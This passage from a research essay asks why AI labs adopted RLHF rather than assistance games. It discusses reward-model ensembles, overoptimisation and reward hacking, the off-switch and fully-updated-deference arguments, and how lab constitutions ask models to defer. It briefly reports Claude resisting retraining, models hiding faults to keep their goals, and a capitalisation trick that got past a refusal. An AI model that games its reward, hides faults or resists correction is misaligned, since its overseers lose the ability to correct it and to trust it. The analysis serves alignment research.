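where r(A) is the total reward that the model predicts for clip A. This is the Boltzmann model of human choice with β set to 1. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of three points raises this to 95%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. RLHF therefore still relies on a human model, with the problems of misspecification that this brings, but the model is in the training program instead of the agent.

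The method needed little human time. With 700 comparisons per task, agents did nearly as well on a set of simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning agents that had access to the true reward. The one-legged robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

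### Where the uncertainty drops out

Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons, which gave them a rough measure of uncertainty. They used disagreement between the models only to decide which clips to show people next, and in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. They trained the policy on the average of the models' scores.

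Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent which can't learn more about its reward function behaves as if it were certain that the true reward is the average of the possibilities. The same applies to a policy trained on averaged scores. Suppose three reward models score a hotel booking for Alice at −40, 10 and 60. The average is 10, so the policy learns to book, just as it would if all three models had scored it at 10. The training program might respond to the disagreement by showing this booking to a human rater, but the disagreement gives the policy no reason to ask Alice.

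People can still correct the objective by collecting more comparisons and training the agent again, which matters a great deal in practice. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Retraining doesn't require the agent's agreement, so it avoids the question that the off-switch game was meant to address. Retraining works as long as the agent can't interfere or has no incentive to.

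### What DeepMind said about assistance games

A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) turned the method into a research agenda at DeepMind. The reward model learns what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it. This separation lets developers test the reward model on its own and replace the agent with a more capable one without starting again.

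The paper compares this with the Berkeley approach. It treats IRL as one way of learning a reward model and finds two shortcomings. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward function, and IRL assumes that people pursue what they want even when this is an inefficient way to communicate it. For example, someone who wants coffee at eight every morning would rather tell a robot so than make the coffee herself for several days while it watches.

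Leike and colleagues note that assistance games address the second shortcoming, but have two reservations. First, the designer must specify a prior over reward functions instead of a reward function, and the agent's performance depends on how good that prior is. Second, the optimal solution is unrealistic because it prescribes the user's behavior as well as the agent's. For example, it might require her to transmit θ in an agreed code. If she knew θ well enough to do that, she could give it to an ordinary agent, but people are usually not aware of all their preferences.

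The second reservation applies to the full solution of the game, where both players follow a coordinated plan. It applies less to later work such as AssistanceZero, which trains only the assistant. Leike and colleagues considered reward modelling the most promising direction, but they credited assistance games with two insights that motivate their own agenda: an agent can pursue a reward function it can't observe directly, and finding efficient ways for people to communicate their intentions is a central problem.

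They expected a good enough reward model to take care of shutdown too. They listed resisting the off switch among the behaviours that users could teach the reward model to score badly. They treated uncertainty as a possible addition, which would let an agent defer to a human or act more cautiously when its reward model was unsure. However, they warned that deep learning could not yet estimate uncertainty well enough to handle unfamiliar situations reliably.

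### One reward model and one turn

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), applied the method to a general language model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 on answers the contractors had written. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. OpenAI trained a single reward model with 6 billion parameters on these rankings, then trained the language model to produce responses that scored highly on it. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

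InstructGPT kept even less uncertainty than the 2017 agents. Its reward model gives each response one number. If two responses get nearly the same score, people may be evenly divided about them, or the reward model's training data may have contained nothing similar. The scores don't show which, although only the second is a reason to collect more evidence.

Because each training episode ends after one response, the set-up also removes the benefit of asking a question. Suppose Alice asks for "the usual hotel", and there is a 60% chance she means one place and a 40% chance she means another. If raters give 1 for the right booking, 0 for the wrong one and 0.3 for a question, the model does best by booking the more likely hotel, which scores 0.6 on average. If the episode continued until she had a room, asking first might score 0.9, which is 1 for the right booking minus 0.1 for the delay.

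Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what each prompt's writer intended and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. This is a sensible way to get consistent data, but it removes some of the cases where a clarifying question would help most. Developers can change this by telling raters to reward good questions. The model would then learn to ask questions because raters like them, and how well it judged when to ask would depend on how well the raters had judged it.

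All of this is much easier to build than an assistance game. The agent needs no model of the person it is helping. It doesn't have to plan for everything it might learn about her, because the reward model gives it a score it can optimise with standard algorithms. The data come from short judgements by people who don't need to be able to do the task themselves, so a company can get more data by hiring more raters.

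### Whether gradient training has room for a prior

A further objection to objective uncertainty is that nobody knows how to put it into a modern AI system. Scott Alexander presents this as one of MIRI's two reasons for scepticism in a post on Astral Codex Ten. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numbers so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. They choose the data and the reward, but they never write down the network's goal, so there is no obvious place to write a probability distribution over goals.

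The difficulty extends beyond uncertain objectives. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that should maximise staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. It would look at some snow and then make paperclips for ever, but nobody knows how to give a network that objective either.

Russell replied that this is true only of systems based entirely on deep learning. Future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program, either because the combination works better or because developers choose it for safety. He pointed out that AlphaZero is an old-fashioned search program with neural networks attached. In a search program, the code that evaluates outcomes is an obvious place for a prior over goals.

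Yudkowsky accepted that people can train powerful systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, but saw two obstacles to going further. Nobody knows whether the same training methods would keep a system pursuing its goal once it was generally intelligent and could build other AIs. The goals also have to be defined in terms of the system's sensor readings or a world that its programmers fully understand. A programmer can reward a system for making a webcam image look a certain way, but doesn't know how to define a goal in terms of the actual paperclips in front of the webcam.

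AssistanceZero came three years later and supports Russell on the narrow point, since it is a hybrid of this kind and tracks its uncertainty about the goal. It does not address Yudkowsky's second obstacle, because its programmers knew every block in its world.

The experiment also suggests that gradient training can produce a network that behaves as if it were uncertain about a goal, if developers put the uncertainty into the training tasks. The collection of hidden blueprints acted as the prior, and the trained network did just as well without searching.

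But this doesn't determine what the network ends up pursuing. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* compares training to evolution, which selected people for reproduction but gave them hunger, ambition and a liking for coin collections. Alexander expects trained AI systems to have a similar mixture of goals, loosely centred on what developers rewarded. As an example of a lesson that didn't generalise, he notes that ChatGPT for a time refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but would answer if the question was typed in alternating capitals. An assistant trained on hidden goals might likewise consult people only about choices like those in its training. RLHF has the same weakness, since training a network against a reward model doesn't guarantee that the network adopts the reward model's standards.

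### Penalising disagreement

Researchers tried to put some uncertainty back into RLHF, mostly to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that the reward model scores highly but people would not. Training against a reward model improves responses up to a point. After that, the predicted reward keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. One takes the average and another takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

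reward = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The following made-up scores from three reward models show how the rules differ when λ is 0.5.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound answer | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A bad answer that fools two of the models | 9, 8, 1 | 6 | 1 | −0.3 |
| A bad answer that fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

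The average prefers the second answer to the first, while the other two rules reject it. All three rules choose the third.

Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of a human, both to measure real quality and to label the training data. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate. Their ensembles had five members.

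They first used the scores to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses. The ensembles improved the final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with accurate labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty led to no overoptimisation, but using the plain average did when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it until the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which made the responses noticeably worse.

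This kind of uncertainty makes a policy cautious without making it consult anyone. In the original hotel example, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice. If Rob judges every option by its worst case, booking is worth −40, so it won't book. Doing nothing is worth 0, and so is asking, because in the worst case she says no. Rob therefore has no reason to prefer asking, although it would be worth 18 to her on average. An assistance-game agent asks because it also counts the cases where she says yes, which a worst-case rule ignores.

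### Why shared errors defeat an ensemble

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this at Google with human-labelled data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then turned each one into five reward models for each of three tasks.

The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Their scores differed much more on responses that were selected for high reward or came from a policy trained to earn it. On two of the tasks, reward models built from different language models gave their top score to a different response out of 16 more than half the time. Each policy had adapted to the quirks of the reward model it was trained on.

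Combining models' scores only makes sense if the scores have the same zero point. Training on comparisons doesn't set one, because adding 100 to a model's score for every response to a prompt leaves its predictions unchanged. The lowest score in an ensemble might then come from the model whose scale happens to start lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

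Ensembles did better than single reward models, and those whose members came from different language models did best, but none eliminated reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and assistants trained to be helpful overused a few standard answer formats. Every ensemble member had learned to score these features highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

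The difference between the two studies may come partly from their data. Coste and colleagues added random errors to the labels, and these tend to cancel out. But if human raters consistently favour long answers, every reward model trained on their choices will learn to favour them too.

A standard result in statistics gives the size of the problem. Suppose each reward model's error has variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. Averaging k models leaves an error with variance

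σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models still leaves 68% of a single model's error variance, and averaging 100 leaves just over 60%. The shared error never shows up as disagreement, so a penalty for disagreement can't reduce it. Training makes the problem worse because it searches for responses with high scores, and a response that every model overrates keeps its high score.

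Later researchers reduced the computation that ensembles need and gave them a better theoretical basis, but did not solve this problem. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one shared network several small outputs, which reduced overoptimisation with little extra computation. It used three outputs because earlier work had found no benefit from four or five ensemble members. However, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that sharing most of a network makes the members more likely to err together. According to the review of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles built from somewhat larger add-on modules resisted reward hacking better than those that differ only in a final layer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty either with an ensemble or by prompting a language model, and uses the estimates to train the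 policy.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, argue that a reward model should produce a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. They derive a cautious reward from it:

cautious reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the distribution, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original language model (earlier sections used β for the human error rate). When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and as β approaches 0, it gives the worst case. In between, it gives approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is Coste and colleagues' rule with λ = 1/(2β). Developers can use the formula to work out how much caution a given amount of uncertainty calls for, but the distribution still has to include the possibility that the reward model is wrong.

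Ensemble disagreement is a poor guide to that possibility. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that using different seeds, or even different models, doesn't guarantee different errors. It cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to how wrong the reward models were. Using that uncertainty to choose questions for raters worked no better than choosing at random, much as Christiano and colleagues had found in some of their tasks. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model. The robot in Carey's sign-error game also failed because its model was misspecified.

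### How the labs now ask for deference

RLHF corrects a wrong objective by retraining the model, so the labs still need models that allow retraining. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the default plan, which a few of the big AI companies have put forward explicitly, is to keep finding situations in which a model behaves badly and train the bad behaviour away. Developers might set traps that tempt the model to do something unethical, or have a trusted AI invent a million strange situations to test the model in. The plan fails if the model hides its faults to keep its present goals, and Alexander takes an experiment in which Claude resisted retraining as proof that models sometimes do this.

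The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values and conduct the company hopes to train into its models. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and to put this above its other values during the current period of AI development. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception, sabotage or escape to resist correction or shutdown.

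The constitution justifies oversight on the grounds that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. This resembles the Berkeley argument, but the priority on not escaping human control is meant to hold regardless of Claude's uncertainty about its own judgement. The relevant doubt is mainly the developers' doubt about the model, so a model that had become sure of its values, and was right about them, would still be expected to accept correction. This avoids the problem of fully updated deference in principle and is closer to Nayebi's ranking of deference above the task. But it loses the main attraction of the off-switch theorem, which is that deference follows from the agent's goal. Training has to instil deference directly and make it hold in situations that the developers never tested.

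The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by the authority of their source, with OpenAI's rules above those of developers and users. The model must not pursue goals beyond what those instructions call for, and the spec rules out self-preservation and evading shutdown as goals. The requirement to accept shutdown therefore comes from the model's place in the ranking and does not depend on how certain it is about what people want.

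Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a research plan, not a set of rules for a particular model. Its first line of defence against misaligned AI is to train models well, using AI systems to help people judge their outputs. Its second is to monitor models and restrict what they can access, so that a misaligned model does less harm. These restrictions are meant for cases where the model's values are wrong, so they can't depend on the model being appropriately uncertain about its objectives. The plan still includes uncertainty estimation as a technique that could strengthen both lines of defence.

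Uncertainty about what a person wants has a larger role in the labs' guidance on unclear requests. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to ask when it is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making easily reversible choices. The Model Spec tells the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the time a question would take. If a request is only mildly unclear, the model should usually give a plausible answer, and can state its assumption or ask a question afterwards.

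The Model Spec's advice is close to the calculation Rob makes about the hotel, and the labs want their models to make that judgement about individual requests. But Anthropic and OpenAI ask their models to comply with shutdown and correction whether or not the models are uncertain about their objectives. These are the cases where the Berkeley researchers most wanted uncertainty to make the agent comply.

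## How far each objection explains the labs' neglect

The frontier labs train their general assistants with RLHF and related methods, and none has announced an assistant trained to solve an assistance game. The technical objections might explain this, but an objection can be correct without influencing anyone's decision, and the people who pressed these objections hardest mostly worked outside the labs.

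### The extent of the neglect

Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games are still "a poorly studied method for training AI assistants" and that researchers had largely dismissed them for complex tasks. Most earlier experiments used small grids and at most about ten possible goals, and the simulated person wanted things like lemons or gemstones.

Universities neglected the approach too. Rohin Shah, who worked on it as a doctoral student at Berkeley before moving to DeepMind, later said there wasn't much work on assistance games anywhere. His impression from outside was that many students at Russell's own centre were working on neural networks instead. What companies want therefore explains only part of the neglect.

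The labs paid the idea some attention. The 2017 paper that introduced the early form of RLHF described its method as a restricted case of the Berkeley framework. DeepMind's 2018 research agenda credited assistance games with two insights, and Everitt, at DeepMind, co-wrote a formal study of when such agents shut down properly. But the labs did not train a product this way or publish a sustained attempt to make the approach work at scale.

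No frontier lab appears to have published a decision against assistance games. The 2018 agenda comes closest, with its objections that designers must supply a good prior and that the optimal solution makes unrealistic demands on the user. Companies rarely explain why they didn't adopt a method, so the lack of a published decision is little evidence of their reasons. Any account of those reasons has to be inferred from dates, careers and remarks by individuals.

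### Proponents who went to the labs

Unfamiliarity can't explain the labs' neglect of the approach, since several of its developers went to work for them. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan co-authored both 2016 papers. Abbeel joined OpenAI that year, and Dragan became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024.

Shah's career is the best documented. According to *Rohin Shah*, a profile by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, his doctoral work was on systems that learn to assist a user without knowing at first what the user wants. After joining DeepMind, he discussed the assistance paradigm on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. The episode's notes list a paper he co-wrote on the benefits of assistance over reward learning. By December 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he led Google DeepMind's safety and alignment research on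 artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people.

Shah and Dragan both knew assistance games very well, but Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, which has Shah as first author and Dragan as last, relies mainly on other methods.

This doesn't prove that they had rejected the approach. A company's safety team has to work on the models the company is training, and in 2025 those were large language models. The research continued at Berkeley. AssistanceZero, which came out the same year with Dragan among its authors, lists only Berkeley affiliations. Its funding came from the National Science Foundation and from a grant to the Berkeley centre by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder.

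### What researchers gave as their reasons

Shah explained his doubts while at Berkeley, in comments on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*. He didn't find the fully updated deference objection very compelling. His "real rejection" was that designers can't easily guarantee a prior that includes the true utility function, and can't be sure of correctly interpreting behaviour as evidence about it. He cited Carey's paper for the first problem. He was talking about a godlike superintelligence, so these doubts needn't apply to a household robot or a chatbot.

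Around 2022, when he was at DeepMind, Shah gave a different reason in an online discussion with Richard Ngo. He thought the disagreement with Russell came from different expectations about how people would build AGI. He and Ngo expected it to come from neural networks, while Russell expected something else. Shah wrote that if he shared Russell's expectation and had to pick an existing research agenda, he would pick assistance games. Even then, he would prefer to see whether insights from aligning neural networks could carry over, which might lead to a new agenda.

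This is the most useful testimony from anyone at a lab, because Shah had worked on the approach and still thought well of it. In the same discussion he estimated a roughly 50% chance that a serious attempt would fail because of an objection Ngo had linked to. He said that if there were no other objections, researchers should obviously try despite those odds. He was speaking for himself, not describing a decision by DeepMind.

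Ngo was much less favourable. He was working on AI governance at OpenAI when Filan interviewed him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). In the discussion with Shah, he estimated that CIRL accounts for less than 5% of the conceptual work needed to solve alignment, and probably less than 1%. Shah compared CIRL to the rocket equation, which is a good reason to be excited even though it leaves nearly all the work of reaching the Moon still to do. Ngo replied that the rocket equation accounts for far more than 5% of the conceptual work. He also said that his main disagreement with Russell did not depend on whether AGI would come from machine learning.

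Ngo's views probably reached many newcomers. His *Alignment research exercises* (2022) ask readers to explain why CIRL doesn't solve the alignment problem, which treats the conclusion as settled. Another exercise asks why reward learning ever works in practice, given that an observer can assign any values to a person. He evidently saw this as a puzzle about reward learning in general.

Ngo also compiled and maintained the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, a course for people entering the field. He revised one passage to say that the theoretical case for using IRL on tasks people can't evaluate rests on "implausibly strong assumptions about human rationality". The same passage has a warning that reward modelling rewards manipulative and deceptive behaviour. Students who read it would have found a serious objection to each method and no clear reason to prefer either. He worked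 in governance and didn't choose how OpenAI trained its models, so these are the opinions of a well-informed colleague.

One reader answered an exercise on CIRL by arguing that a CIRL agent learns only as well as its human overseer can teach it, so the method is unlikely to work for an agent with superhuman abilities. RLHF has the same limitation, because its raters have to judge the outputs.

Ivan Vendrov, a defender of objective uncertainty, wrote in June 2022 that almost none of the alignment researchers he knew considered it promising. Their most common objection seemed to be fully updated deference. Vendrov was writing to refute this objection, so he had some interest in presenting it as common. But Adam Gleave, who worked on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, had a similar impression of opinion on the forum where Vendrov posted. Neither reported a poll or described the views of a lab,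 and many alignment researchers who write on forums have no say in how companies train models.

Paul Christiano replied to Vendrov that he wasn't convinced uncertainty about rewards addressed the major problems. By then he had left OpenAI and was running the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He also suggested that critics might really be objecting that the assistance game restates the alignment problem instead of offering an approach to it. If so, the assistance game was never competing with RLHF, and researchers should compare it with other statements of the problem. Christiano tentatively attributed this objection to Yudkowsky and Ngo.

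Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as primarily an analytical tool, and Vendrov agreed, which fits this reading. It also makes the neglect less puzzling, because a tool for analyzing a problem doesn't give a company a way to train a model. AssistanceZero weakens this explanation because it used an assistance game directly as a training task.

Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons why researchers had avoided complex assistance games. Planning under uncertainty about rewards had a reputation for being intractable, and the method needs a model that can predict how people will respond to the assistant. They support the first reason with the complexity theorems of 1987 and 2003, not with anything a lab wrote. They were also offering solutions to these two problems, which gave them a reason to present the two as the main obstacles. Their account is still valuable because they tried to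 build such a system and saw where it failed.

### Four tests

If an objection helped turn the labs away from assistance games, four things should be true of it:

- Researchers knew about it before the labs committed themselves to RLHF.
- It counts against assistance games more than it counts against RLHF.
- Somebody at a lab gave it as a reason.
- The labs showed new interest after somebody answered it, at least in part.

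The first test is complicated because the labs committed in stages. OpenAI and DeepMind published the early method in June 2017, DeepMind made reward modelling a research agenda in November 2018, and OpenAI applied the method to a general language model with InstructGPT in 2022. The table uses the earliest date. An objection raised after that can't have caused the first step, but it could have discouraged the labs from changing course.

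| Objection | Known before June 2017? | Spares RLHF? | Raised by someone at a lab? | New interest after an answer? | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior or reward function | In outline | No | Yes, in 2018 | No full answer yet | Small |
| Wrong model of the human | Yes | Partly | Yes, in 2018 | None visible after partial answers | Moderate |
| Values can't be read off behaviour | Yes | No | Yes, in 2018 | None visible after partial answers | Small |
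| Fully updated deference | Probably | Partly | Yes, around 2022 | None visible; the answers are disputed | Small on products, larger on safety research |
| Planning is too hard | Yes, since 1987 | Yes | Not in public | None visible after answers in 2018 and 2025 | Moderate |
| Poor fit with gradient training | Not in this form | Mostly | Yes, in 2018 and around 2022 | None visible after a partial answer in 2025 | Large |

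Misspecification has the clearest support from lab researchers. DeepMind's 2018 agenda criticized assistance-game agents for being only as good as their priors, and Shah made the same criticism at Berkeley. But reward models can be wrong too, and the labs kept using RLHF after their own researchers had shown that policies exploit those models' errors. Gleave also observed that Carey's games didn't lead people to give up on CIRL.

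With present systems, developers can retrain an assistance-game agent as well as a model trained with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, could have changed their collection of houses and trained AssistanceZero again, and the agent could not have prevented it. If an agent could prevent retraining, a lab would have a good reason to prefer RLHF. It could argue that the same mistake is less serious there, because developers can collect more comparisons and train again, while an assistance-game agent with a bad prior dismisses correction.

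The objection about human models combines two objections, and only the second is specific to assistance games. The first is that the method has to interpret human choices and goes wrong if people err in ways the designers didn't expect, which is also true of RLHF. The second is that RLHF needs only a formula for how raters choose between two outputs, while an assistance game also needs a simulated person who responds sensibly to whatever the assistant does over a whole task. Building this simulated person is extra work, and an unrealistic one can ruin the assistant, as the Minecraft experiments showed. The 2018 agenda's complaint about unrealistic users is slightly different, because it concerned the joint strategy that the theory prescribes.

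The impossibility results about inferring values are connected to the labs through Christiano, who published the practical version of the argument in 2015 and was first author of the RLHF paper in 2017. The 2017 paper justifies using comparisons on the practical ground that people can often judge a task they can't demonstrate, rather than on a loss of faith in inferring values from behaviour. The impossibility results also apply to comparisons, because a rater's choice is behaviour too.

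Christiano's doubts may still have encouraged him to attempt less. In his reply to Vendrov he distinguished between ambitious value learning, which tries to discover everything a person wants, and narrow value learning, which tries to learn more limited preferences. A program that learns which of two backflips looks better has a narrow aim, and Christiano had considered simple models of human error adequate for narrow tasks. But narrow value learning is compatible with an assistance game, and Fern and colleagues had built narrow assistants of that kind years earlier.

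The fully updated deference objection was popular among the researchers Vendrov knew, and Ngo is the clearest example of somebody at a lab who found it persuasive. Shah, who came to lead the relevant research at Google DeepMind, was not persuaded. The objection also seems unlikely to have mattered to a team deciding how to make GPT-3 follow instructions, because it is about a capable agent that has learned nearly everything about its objective.

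RLHF avoids the argument only in a narrow sense. A model trained to accept shutdown doesn't stop accepting it when its uncertainty runs out, because its deference never depended on uncertainty. But the argument's proponents expect such training to fail too. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces material from MIRI researchers, considers an AI similar to today's language models whose developers have trained it not to resist modification. MIRI expects that training to produce "brittle proxies for corrigibility", which look right in testing but fail as the system becomes more capable.

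According to the same source, MIRI ran workshops on the shutdown problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody came up with a really good idea. MIRI now wishes it had called this the preference-learning problem. The difficulty, as MIRI sees it, is to build any agent that learns preferences from people and doesn't remove its learning machinery, manipulate the people, or work out what it will end up learning and ignore their later corrections. A lab that accepted this reasoning would have had reason to stop rather than to move from assistance games to RLHF.

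The planning objection easily passes the first two tests. The complexity theorem is from 1987, and RLHF avoids most of the difficulty by rating one response at a time. There is much less evidence that the labs cared about the objection. DeepMind's 2018 agenda does not include it among its two reservations, and the clearest statement that the planning difficulty held the field back comes from Berkeley.

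The dates also give reason to doubt that the obstacle was large for a company. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which DeepMind published eight years earlier, in 2017, and Laidlaw and colleagues designed their Minecraft game to be small enough for university teams to train agents in. DeepMind already had the basic algorithm and far more computing power in 2017, so it could probably have attempted something similar then. A widespread belief that the problem was hopeless may have mattered more than the amount of computation needed to solve it approximately.

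The labs also didn't visibly react when planning came to need less computation. Malik and colleagues made exact planning far faster in a small cooking game in 2018, and no large project followed at a lab. After AssistanceZero appeared in 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 and Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 still relied on rules and priorities for deference. This is a weak test, because a cooking game and a Minecraft grid differ greatly from a commercial assistant, and documents about a model's conduct don't describe every experiment a company is running. The labs have also begun to train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, so the number of steps alone no longer rules out a training method. But developers state the goal at the start of most of these tasks, whereas the assistant in an assistance game has to discover it.

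Poor fit with gradient training best explains the neglect, because it makes objective uncertainty harder to build but barely affects RLHF, which itself trains a network by gradient descent. According to the 2018 agenda, deep learning couldn't yet estimate uncertainty reliably in unfamiliar situations. Shah's later remarks are more direct evidence, because he traced the disagreement with Russell to whether AGI would come from neural networks.

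Critics only spelled this objection out in detail after the labs had chosen RLHF, so the published argument can't have influenced that choice in 2017. The underlying problem could still have done so, because researchers who already trained neural networks would have looked for a method that produced a score to train against, and a reward model supplies one. The objection mostly doesn't apply to RLHF, but it does in part, because nobody can specify what goal a network will adopt under either method. It is also weaker now, since AssistanceZero trained a network that keeps track of its uncertainty about a goal, at least in a world its programmers fully understood.

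### Product decisions and research decisions

The objections seem more or less important depending on which decision they are meant to explain. A company had to decide how to train the assistants it sells, and also what its safety researchers should study, including methods that might not be useful for years.

The usefulness of RLHF may by itself explain the first decision. InstructGPT showed that ordinary raters and standard algorithms were enough to make people strongly prefer a language model's answers. Assistance games had no comparable result, so a company would probably have chosen RLHF even if nobody had ever criticised them.

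Usefulness explains the second decision much less well. The 2017 experiments involved robots and Atari games, so the researchers were not choosing a chatbot that already sold. And a lab that used RLHF in all its products could still have paid a few researchers to work on assistance games, as it paid others to study methods with no immediate use. The opinions of people like Shah and Ngo, and the arguments that circulated among alignment researchers, matter more here. The objections about fully updated deference and misspecification could have discouraged safety teams from taking up the approach even if product teams never heard of them.

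### Language models that already know what people usually want

Part of the original case for objective uncertainty was that machines wouldn't know ordinary human wishes and would do damage as a result. An example from Shah's own research at Berkeley is *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, which considers a robot that has a fragile vase in its way and hasn't been told that vases matter. An indifferent person would probably have knocked the vase over by now, so the robot can infer from the unbroken vase that people want to keep it intact.

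Modern language models don't need to infer common human preferences from scratch. Their training text contains enough information about these preferences for them to answer correctly when asked, for example, whether people mind a robot breaking their vases. Once such models existed, a method for discovering common preferences was much less useful, and researchers had reason to move to other problems.

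This explains a loss of interest from about 2020 better than it explains the labs' choice in 2017, when no such model was available. It also applies only to wishes that most people share. A model may be able to predict that guests like quiet rooms but not which hotel Alice means by "the usual one". The assistant is still uncertain about the particular user, and a method that rewards it for asking still has an advantage.

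### Worry about the goals that training produces

Many safety researchers came to worry less about the choice of objective than about inner misalignment, in which training produces a network that pursues an objective other than the chosen one. Anyone who considers inner misalignment the main danger will think that assistance games, though careful, address a different problem.

When another participant in the discussion listed ideas that seemed more valuable than CIRL, Shah ranked assistance games above all of them except inner optimisation, the possibility that a trained system develops its own search for a goal. He added that inner optimisation is much less of a concern if developers don't obtain intelligence the way neural network training does, by searching through a vast number of programs. The worry about goals and the objection about gradient training therefore have a common source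 and aren't two independent explanations.

This worry can explain why safety researchers at the labs worked on inspecting, testing and monitoring networks instead of on a better formal objective, but not why a lab would train products with RLHF, which it affects just as much. It also fits the careers of Shah and Dragan, whose 2025 plan includes a line of defence for models whose values turn out to be wrong.

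### The missing demonstration

The first RLHF paper showed that the method worked by training a robot to do backflips. The 2016 papers on objective uncertainty had only theorems and small simulations, and no assistance-game agent helped real people with a complicated task until 2025. In the meantime, anyone choosing a project had to guess what objective uncertainty might achieve beyond those simulations.

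The lack of a demonstration is partly a result of the neglect, though. Shah said that few people were studying how the agent should update its beliefs about human values, partly because there was little work on assistance games in general and partly because the problem is hard to study in academia. The labs had the staff and the computers, but published no large attempt of their own. The planning and human-model problems also contributed to the lack of a demonstration, since they kept earlier experiments small. Those two objections could therefore have influenced the labs without anyone there citing them, because an engineer who had never read a complexity theorem would still have noticed how small the experiments were.

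### Fixing problems as they appear

Objective uncertainty appeals most to people who think developers may not get a second chance. If an AI system might one day prevent its own correction, developers have to make it willing to accept correction before then. People who expect to notice problems early and fix them need that guarantee less.

Shah has held the more optimistic view for years. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* records that in August 2019, as a student at Berkeley, he estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people concerned about the long-term future. He called the figure extremely rough. In November 2021, at DeepMind, he told Yudkowsky that many methods that don't solve the problem still raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes deadly. He has said his team usually plans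 for problems three months to five years ahead.

On that timescale, a safety team will choose methods that work on next year's model. It will care less about whether an agent far more capable than people would defer to them, and less about objections that apply only to such an agent. This may be why Shah spent his time on something else, even though he thought well of assistance games and doubted that fully updated deference refuted them.

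Shah's optimism can't explain the neglect at every lab, and others in the field strongly disagree with it. In the December 2025 interview, he acknowledged some risk that good behaviour won't carry over once AI systems are powerful enough to take control. But he thought researchers could already make progress on overseeing superhuman systems and understanding what happens inside them. He and Wiblin also discussed why success in aligning current models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones.
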